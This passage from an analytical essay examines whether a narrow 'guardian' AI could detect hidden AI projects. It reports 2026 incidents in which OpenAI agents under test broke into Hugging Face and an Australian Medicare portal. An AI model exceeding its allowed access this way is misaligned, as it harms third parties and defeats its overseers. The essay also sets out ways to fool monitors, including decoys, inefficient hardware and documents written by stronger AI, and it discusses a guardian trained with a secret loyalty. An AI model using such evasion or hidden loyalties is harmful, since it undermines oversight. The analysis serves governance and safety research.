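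Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, which the US had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Few outsiders expected anyone to revive it. The scale of the programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

Better statistics wouldn't have helped the inspectors, since their tests applied only to material Iraq had declared. A guardian with the same access would have confirmed the same accounts more quickly. To find the programme, it would have needed to inspect the other buildings or consider a method that experts had dismissed.

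AI projects could similarly use less efficient methods to avoid detection. A guardian trained to look for rows of modern Nvidia chips might miss a cluster built from older or unusual hardware, though the cluster would need more electricity for the same work.

### Decoys

A builder can also hide by creating false alarms, which are already likely to outnumber real ones. Suppose a guardian flags 12 sites in a month and investigators have time to visit all 12. If a builder adds 48 convincing decoys, investigators can visit only 12 of the 60 flagged sites that month, and a real site's chance of a visit drops from 100% to 20%. Clearing the whole list would take five months, while a project with 1,000 H100s can reach the lowest proposed compute ceiling in about one month.

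Such decoys needn't be expensive. A warehouse full of electric heaters can draw about a megawatt, as much as a cluster of 1,000 H100s. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $58,000 a month per decoy, or $2.8 million a month for all 48. The real chips would cost roughly ten times as much. The builder would also have to rent the buildings, but could save money by faking only paperwork, such as suspicious purchase orders or anonymous tips about innocent companies.

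The guardian's forensic skill is a good defence against physical decoys. Somebody has to rent 48 warehouses and buy the heaters, and a detector that excels at tracing shell companies may connect the leases and purchases. An agreement could also make building a decoy a violation in itself, so finding one would justify searching everything else its owner controls. False tips are harder to punish because they can be anonymous. Investigators could prioritise tips with details they can check remotely, though this would delay some honest tips.

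### When the builder has a better AI

A builder could also have a capable AI write the permits, contracts and emails that the guardian reads. The guardian would then be judging the work of a better planner than itself.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some oversight of this kind can't work if it relies on a filter that checks an AI model's inputs or outputs without access to the model's internals. Its main theorem is that for some models, certain harmful requests can't be distinguished from innocent ones by any filter that runs much faster than the model. A second theorem shows that in some settings, no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, even if it runs for longer than the model does.

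Both theorems rely on a cryptographic assumption that certain calculations take a minimum amount of time, no matter what method is used. They also require the filter to let most innocent cases through, since it could otherwise succeed by blocking everything. The resulting limit resembles the earlier one on what detectors can recover, except that here the data does contain a sign of the project, but the filter can't compute it in time.

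The theorems show that such models are possible, not that they are common. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but say that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, such as a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

They also criticise Scientist AI, the predictor without goals that Bengio and colleagues propose. If a guardrail has to be as capable as the untrusted AI it checks, they ask, why not use the guardrail instead? This is a fair question for a company that can choose which AI to run, but it matters less for a guardian, which has to police systems that other people have chosen to run.

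The theorems count against having a guardian judge documents written by a stronger AI, and strengthen the case for relying on physical traces such as heat. Ideally, the guardian would find the data centre before the planner inside it starts running.

### Strategy that is itself narrow

Many of these exploits depend on predicting the defender. India's engineers knew when the satellites would pass, and Iraq knew which rooms the inspectors would visit. An obvious remedy is for the defender to be unpredictable, which doesn't require general strategic skill. Wang and colleagues mention counterfactual regret minimization, an algorithm that has beaten professional poker players. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it approaches an equilibrium, a strategy that an opponent can't exploit. A program that plays poker this way excels at one kind of strategy but can't plan anything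 else, so it wouldn't exceed the limit on a guardian's planning across many domains.

Inspection games apply the same idea to cheating. Suppose a builder gains g from a secret project that escapes detection and pays a penalty F if inspectors find it. If the probability of detection is p, cheating has an expected value of

(1 − p)g − pF

The builder does better by complying if this is negative, so inspections deter cheating when

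pF > (1 − p)g

The chance of detection, p, times the penalty, F, must exceed the chance of escape, 1 − p, times the gain, g. Inspectors therefore need a detection probability of p > g / (g + F).

| Penalty compared with the gain | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| One tenth | 91% |
| One hundredth | 99% |

A weak detector can deter a company that would lose far more from a ban than it could gain from one secret model. It probably can't deter a government that expects superintelligence to make it the dominant power, because no realistic penalty is comparable to that gain. Deterrence also requires the builder to believe the stated probability of detection, since a builder who is wrongly confident of escaping detection will go ahead anyway.

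When inspectors can't visit every site, they should divide their visits so that no site is a better place to cheat than another. Suppose a cheater would gain 30 from a project at a large site or 10 from one at a small site, and the penalty is 20. Inspectors can visit only one site, but they always find a project there.

| Inspectors' rule | Value of cheating at the large site | Value of cheating at the small site |
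|---|---|---|
| Always visit the large site | −20 | +10 |
| Toss a fair coin | +5 | −5 |
| Visit the large site with probability 5/8 | −1.25 | −1.25 |

Only the last rule deters the builder everywhere, and it works even if the builder knows the probabilities. The inspectors have to keep only each day's choice secret, which is a big advantage over a detector whose blind spots have to stay secret.

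In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes), software built by researchers at the University of Southern California led by Milind Tambe. It schedules checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. Police and the researchers estimate what an attack on each target would be worth to different kinds of attacker. The software is designed for attackers who watch the patrols before they act. It calculates the best probabilities for placing each checkpoint and patrol, then uses them to draw a schedule at random. The same group later built schedulers for US air marshals and the Coast Guard.

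ARMOR shows that police can use narrow strategic software in their daily work. It is much harder to establish whether ARMOR prevents attacks, because attacks on airports are rare. A guardian could use similar software to choose which data centres to inspect and when satellites should photograph them.

### Moves outside the game

An inspection game's guarantee covers only the moves in its model. ARMOR's schedule for roads and terminals gives no protection against an attacker who sends a drone over the fence. Iraq's inspectors could have randomised their visits perfectly and still found nothing, because the programme was in buildings that weren't part of the game. The detection probability there was zero, so by the deterrence condition no penalty would have been large enough to deter Iraq.

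AI builders have several such moves. They could rent computing under false names at declared sites, steal a finished AI system, or switch to a training method that needs much less hardware. Analysts can add each move to the model once they think of it, and the software can then recalculate the schedule. But deciding what belongs in the model is much closer to general strategy than solving the model is. An uneven guardian can contribute human-level ideas, and its operators can pay teams to look for gaps, as the Go researchers did, but the operators can't know when the list of moves is complete.

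Closing a gap in the rules can take even longer than noticing it. The IAEA's main legal response to Iraq's secret nuclear program was a protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites. Its board approved the protocol in 1997, six years after the program was discovered, and it binds only the states that accept it. A guardian could draft such a change quickly, but governments would still have to agree to it.

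## From alarm to action when strategy stays at human level

A guardian with uneven abilities can show where a hidden AI project is and who runs it, but people still have to choose a response and carry it out before the project finishes. Past warnings suggest that people often fail to do this even when the evidence is good.

### The timing condition

Let t_detect be the time from the start of a project to the guardian's alarm, t_decide the time officials take to choose a response, and t_act the time that response takes to stop the project. If the project needs time P to finish, the guardian helps only when

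t_detect + t_decide + t_act < P

A better detector can shorten only the first of these delays. Suppose the alarm comes after 30 days, officials take 60 days to decide, and closing the site takes another 45. The table applies these invented delays to two of the hidden clusters from the earlier calculations.

| Response | 100,000 H100s, 290 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | 10,000 H100s, 3 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
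|---|---|---|
| Alarm after 30 days, decision in 60, closure in 45 | 155 days to spare | 132 days too late |
| Immediate alarm, decision in 60 days, closure in 45 | 185 days to spare | 102 days too late |
| Immediate alarm, decision in 1 day, closure in 1 day | 288 days to spare | 1 day to spare |

The long project leaves enough time for even a slow detector and slow officials. A perfect detector doesn't help with the short one unless governments can decide and act within three days, which they rarely do.

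An alarm can come before training starts. Buying 10,000 chips, installing them and connecting the cooling takes months, and an alarm based on that work gives officials those months to respond as well. They don't get this extra time when a group has stolen model weights.

Slow official action also reduces the chance that an alarm comes early enough. Suppose a project needs ten months, and the guardian checks the site at the start of each month with a 50% chance of noticing it. If people need four months to decide and act, an alarm from any of the first six checks is early enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. If they need eight months, only the first two checks count, and the chance falls to 75%. To restore the 98% chance, the guardian would need an 87.5% chance of noticing the project at each check. The real loss could be larger, because repeated checks of one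 site are rarely independent.

### Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War

By late 1941, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and Washington expected war. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that the US had plenty of evidence pointing to the attack. But analysts also had many more irrelevant and misleading reports, which she called noise, and the important signals were easy to pick out only afterwards.

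Some warnings did get through. Washington sent Hawaii a war warning on 27 November, but the army's commander there thought the main danger was sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together so guards could watch them, which made them easy to bomb. On the morning of 7 December, radar operators picked up a large formation of aircraft almost an hour before the first bombs fell. The officer they told assumed it was a group of American bombers due from California. A last warning from Washington went by commercial telegraph and reached the commander after the attack.

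A superhuman detector would probably have helped separate signals from noise. It would have helped less with the November warning, which was correct but led to the wrong precautions. The people who devise the strategy need to know both that a threat exists and what kind it is.

In October 1973, Israel's defence depended on reservists, who needed about 48 hours to mobilise, and military intelligence had promised at least that much notice. Israeli analysts could see Egyptian and Syrian forces massing, but they believed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had weapons that could counter Israel's air force, and that Syria wouldn't attack alone. Israel had also called up some reservists that spring, at considerable expense, and no attack had come.

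Early on 6 October, a senior Egyptian source warned Israel that war would begin that day. Within hours, Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large mobilisation but rejected a pre-emptive strike, partly because she feared losing American support. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 pm, roughly ten hours after the warning reached Israel's leaders.

The source was right and Meir acted quickly, but t_act was 48 hours and only ten hours remained. Israel could have met the timing condition only by acting on the earlier, weaker evidence. That would have meant accepting more false alarms like the one in the spring, and each false alarm makes officials less willing to respond to the next alarm.

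### Hugging Face and Medicare

Similar delays occurred in two 2026 incidents where AI agents were the threat. In both, OpenAI agents gained access to outside systems during the company's internal tests.

The first victim was Hugging Face, the model repository. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates a relevant alert to 27 June. On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, although an internal team had noticed related behaviour a month earlier. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical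 Report* says the company noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July and took its first containment measures on 20 July.

23 days passed between the June alert and containment, and the attack peaked about two weeks after the alert. OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation in that time, and it has since admitted that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Detection was imperfect, but the failure on 27 June was one of judgement. The staff may well have been used to alerts that turned out to be harmless, so their decision looks worse in hindsight.

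The second incident involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from emails and text messages that the government later released.

| Stage | Dates in 2026, Australian time | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 |
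| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Until the Prime Minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts." OpenAI then emailed a public inbox for security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that staff checked that inbox only once a day and often received hoaxes there. They took another five days to tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

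A perfect detector inside OpenAI would have removed the first 54 days of delay but left the other 38. A guardian that reported directly to the Australian government could also have removed most of those 38 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has asked why the government's own systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

These delays are probably longer than they would be in an obvious emergency, since OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. But officials can treat an alarm as an emergency only if it reaches them and they recognise it as one.

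### Whether human strategy is too weak

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that a limited system could never do enough. He says the first developers of powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act," one large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it only mildly overstates the power required. He claims "there are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that an AI weak enough to be safe can't do anything on that scale.

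His reason is that people can't solve the problem themselves, because their opponents don't want it solved and are roughly as capable as they are. They therefore need a machine that can do things they couldn't work out, and such a machine is dangerous. An uneven guardian can't give this kind of superhuman help with strategy, because its planning is limited.

This argument is strong if people mostly lack strategic skill, but they may lack information instead. A guardian might help a government that wants to close an illegal data centre but can't find it, while a better detector does little for a government that knows where the site is but won't confront the nuclear power that owns it. The second government would need more courage, more allies or a much cleverer plan.

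Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examines the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent can stop another from gaining a decisive advantage. If true, this would be even worse for the uneven design. People would have to build one superintelligent agent to guard against another, and the two might then cooperate against them.

Carlsmith finds the hypothesis worryingly plausible but not obvious. He thinks less intelligent agents, including ones with very lopsided abilities, could help a lot, and that systems that aren't agents could do some of the work. But he is quite pessimistic about people relying on fairly weak AI to contain a full superintelligence, which could use strategies that nobody would think of or recognise in time. Even familiar strategies can be too numerous to block. In his example, a skilled robber guarding a painting against an equally skilled robber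 may know a huge number of ways to steal it and still be unable to prevent them all.

The best reply is that an uneven guardian should never have to contain a superintelligence, because its job is to find a project while the only opponents it faces are the people trying to hide that project. This makes the timing condition stricter. P has to end when the new system can start planning its own defence, which may be well before its training finishes. The reply also assumes that the builders don't yet have a capable AI helping them.

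Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the need for a single decisive act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that well-aligned AI can lower the risk in several smaller ways, such as by speeding up safety research and demonstrating convincingly that other systems are dangerous. He also thinks states would correctly see a laboratory seeking overwhelming power as a threat to their existence, and would respond more effectively than Yudkowsky expects.

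On this view, a guardian could expose one illegal project at a time, and each discovery would give governments a reason to cooperate, so it wouldn't have to save the world by itself. But Christiano isn't confident that governments would respond well. He thinks there may be no consensus about the danger until it is already serious, and COVID made him less hopeful that humanity would handle a new challenge well. His reply weakens the case for a machine with superhuman strategy, but it gives less support to relying on officials.

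In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch suggests dividing the work of a large change among many states and companies. A laboratory that planned to act alone would frighten its competitors into racing it, and would have to employ people willing to violate other companies' property and other states' borders. Dividing the work avoids both problems, but the participants then have to agree, which usually makes t_decide longer.

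### Deterrence by sabotage

States could also respond to an alarm without waiting for a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Their responses could escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. If all states know these steps in advance, they are less likely to mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.

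Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already largely exists, because sabotage is fairly easy and protection is hard. Building a very large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They recommend placing data centres far from cities and opening them to inspection, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

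MAIM seems well suited to an uneven guardian. The guardian would identify the dangerous projects, and states already have people who know how to disrupt them. Sabotage could also buy time for slower measures. If it delays a project by s, the timing condition becomes

t_detect + t_decide + t_act < P + s

For example, if a project needs 290 days and a full diplomatic response takes 320, disrupting the project for two months would give the response enough time to finish first.

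In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that deterrence would hold without a lot of work. For it to hold, each state has to believe that superintelligence is near and important, that its rivals believe this too, and that those rivals would attack successfully or go to war over it. North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Mowshowitz also questions what a few months of disruption would achieve, since a developer can keep backups. He expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors.

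A guardian would help with one of these weaknesses, because states could be more confident that they would notice a secret project. It wouldn't make them more willing to risk a war. The necessary success rate may also be very high. Suppose a project costs c, success is worth g to the state behind it, and p is the chance that sabotage stops it permanently. The project isn't worth starting when

(1 − p)g < c

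With a cost of $100 billion and a gain of $10 trillion, p has to exceed 99%. Sabotage that only delays the project by a few months doesn't count towards p. A false alarm from the guardian could also lead to an attack on an innocent data centre, which could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

### Three ways to supply the strategy

Somebody has to choose between inspection, sanctions, sabotage and doing nothing. Officials could decide alone or with AI advisers, or governments could agree on fixed rules that trigger a response. The speeds below are rough judgements.

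| Source of strategy | Speed | Likely errors | Added agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Days to months | Wrong assumptions, fear of overreacting | None |
| Officials with AI advisers | Hours to weeks | Bad advice that officials fail to spot | Depends on how well the adviser plans |
| Fixed rules | Seconds to hours | False alarms, unforeseen cases | Little planning, but more power to act |

Officials can act quickly when they agree that a threat is serious. On 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and on 28 October the Soviet Union promised to remove the missiles. Two weeks would be enough time to stop a training run that takes months. But Kennedy faced one crisis and knew where the missiles were and who owned them, while officials relying on a guardian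 might face a dozen alarms a month, most of them false.

AI advisers could shorten the time it takes to gather facts and draft plans before a decision. If that work takes eight days out of ten, an instant adviser would reduce the total to two days. An adviser that plans no better than people could provide this speed, but it wouldn't raise the quality of planning above the human level. A superhuman adviser might, but combining it with a guardian that knows what every laboratory is doing would come close to recreating Goertzel's Nanny in two parts, with officials in between.

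Those officials would provide real control only if they could reliably check the plans they were given. Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't do this for a superhuman system's plans for a pivotal act. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong, because checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. He may be right about research and engineering, where people can run tests. But a plan for confronting a hostile state is hard to test, and officials with three days to decide may not check it properly anyway.

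Governments already use fixed rules where people react too slowly. During most of the trading day, for example, US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls 7%. A similar rule might have helped OpenAI on 27 June by pausing the evaluation after every such alert until someone had investigated the alert thoroughly. OpenAI would have lost some testing time but might have prevented the attack.

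Fixed rules are most dangerous when the response can't be undone. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the US had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. He was right, and a rule requiring retaliation would have been disastrous.

Critch's example of a pivotal outcome includes a fixed rule that a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asks who would control the emitters and what would happen to countries that refused monitoring. Another commenter asks how often the system would fire by mistake, and whether it would fire into Russia or China.

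A sensible compromise is to automate only responses that people can quickly reverse. Suppose every alarm cuts the power to a site for two days while investigators inspect it. In the earlier example of 10,000 sites, about ten innocent ones a month would lose two days. That is 20 site-days out of 300,000, or less than 0.01% of the total operating time. An outage would do much more harm at a data centre that serves hospitals, so the rules would need exceptions, and builders would look for ways to qualify for them.

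Automatic pauses have two bigger weaknesses. They work only at sites where somebody can cut the power remotely, which excludes a hidden site with its own generator. Builders could also study the published rules and stay just below the threshold, or plant evidence at a competitor's site to get it shut down.

### Who directs the guardian

All of these arrangements assume that the people in charge want to prevent dangerous AI. A detector with no aims of its own would lack the Nanny's inhibition against defying a strong majority. With the right data, it could find a journalist's sources as easily as a hidden data centre. The uneven design therefore reduces the risk that the machine pursues the wrong goals, but increases the risk that people misuse it.

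Turchin thinks that a corrupt government mostly pursues short-term profit and its own survival, which also makes its strategic decisions worse. He expects that a state that used narrow AI to dominate the world would more likely have nationalist or sectarian goals than want to prevent superintelligence. He adds that often nobody watches the people who run centralised surveillance systems. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime impossible to remove.

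The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the most detailed version of such a system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. To show what very effective policing might involve, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around their neck fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and sends suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police.

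In Bostrom's scheme, as with the uneven guardian, machines detect and people decide what to do. He presents it as an illustration and acknowledges that such surveillance could support tyranny. He estimates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world economic output. For 8 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year.

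False alarms could make the human work much more expensive. If each person triggered one false alarm a year and an officer spent five minutes on it, the world would need about 370,000 officers, each working 1,800 hours a year. With one false alarm per person a day, it would need about 135 million. An accurate detector makes worldwide surveillance affordable, so a more accurate guardian would also be more useful to a tyrant.

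In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how AI could help a small group seize power. Coup leaders have traditionally needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people could refuse. AI that can do their jobs would weaken this check. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to powerful AI by a few people.

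An uneven guardian plans too poorly to replace a general staff, so it would be less useful for running a coup than a more general system. It could still tell the plotters which officers were likely to resist and who had started to suspect them. Its developers could also give it a very simple secret loyalty by training it to overlook their own projects, and each omission would look like an ordinary detection failure.

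### Safeguards against the operators

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI to help with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and shared access to the most capable systems. Audits seem particularly practical for a guardian. Inspectors from several countries could plant decoy projects with different apparent owners and compare how often the guardian finds each owner's projects. But an audit with 20 decoys per country would easily miss a loyalty that protects only one site.

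It is harder to implement a rule that the guardian must refuse to help with a coup. The guardian would have to recognise when a request to trace someone's contacts is part of an illegal seizure of power. That takes political judgement, and a system that acts on such judgement has an aim of its own. Each refusal rule its developers add makes the guardian a little less like a neutral detector.

Several governments could share control instead. Suppose five governments decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of approving a justified response within a week and a 10% chance of approving an abusive one.

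| Who must approve | Justified response goes ahead within a week | Abusive response goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 90% | 10% |
| Any three of the five | 99% | 0.9% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring approval from three of five governments prevents more abuse and blocks fewer justified responses than relying on one government. Requiring all five to approve prevents nearly all abuse but blocks many justified responses. Real governments don't decide independently, since allies tend to vote together. The strongest governments would probably also insist on a veto, as they did at the UN Security Council, and could then use it to protect their own projects.

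Another option is to limit what the operators can see. In Bostrom's scheme, software hides faces until an investigation needs them, and both AI and people monitor the officers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that examine code on site and report only whether a project complies, without revealing its secrets. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. Both safeguards depend on whoever controls the software, and a government that has decided to abuse the system can order its engineers to remove the restrictions.

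A guardian that receives only physical data, such as satellite images and power records, is harder to abuse because it can't read anyone's messages. Physical data may be enough to enforce an agreement that forbids only large clusters. If the agreement also forbids projects that fit in a shipping container, the guardian's operators will need emails, purchases and employment records, which are most of what a secret police force would want. Governments that set a low compute ceiling to be safer from AI would therefore have to accept much more danger from whoever runs the guardian.
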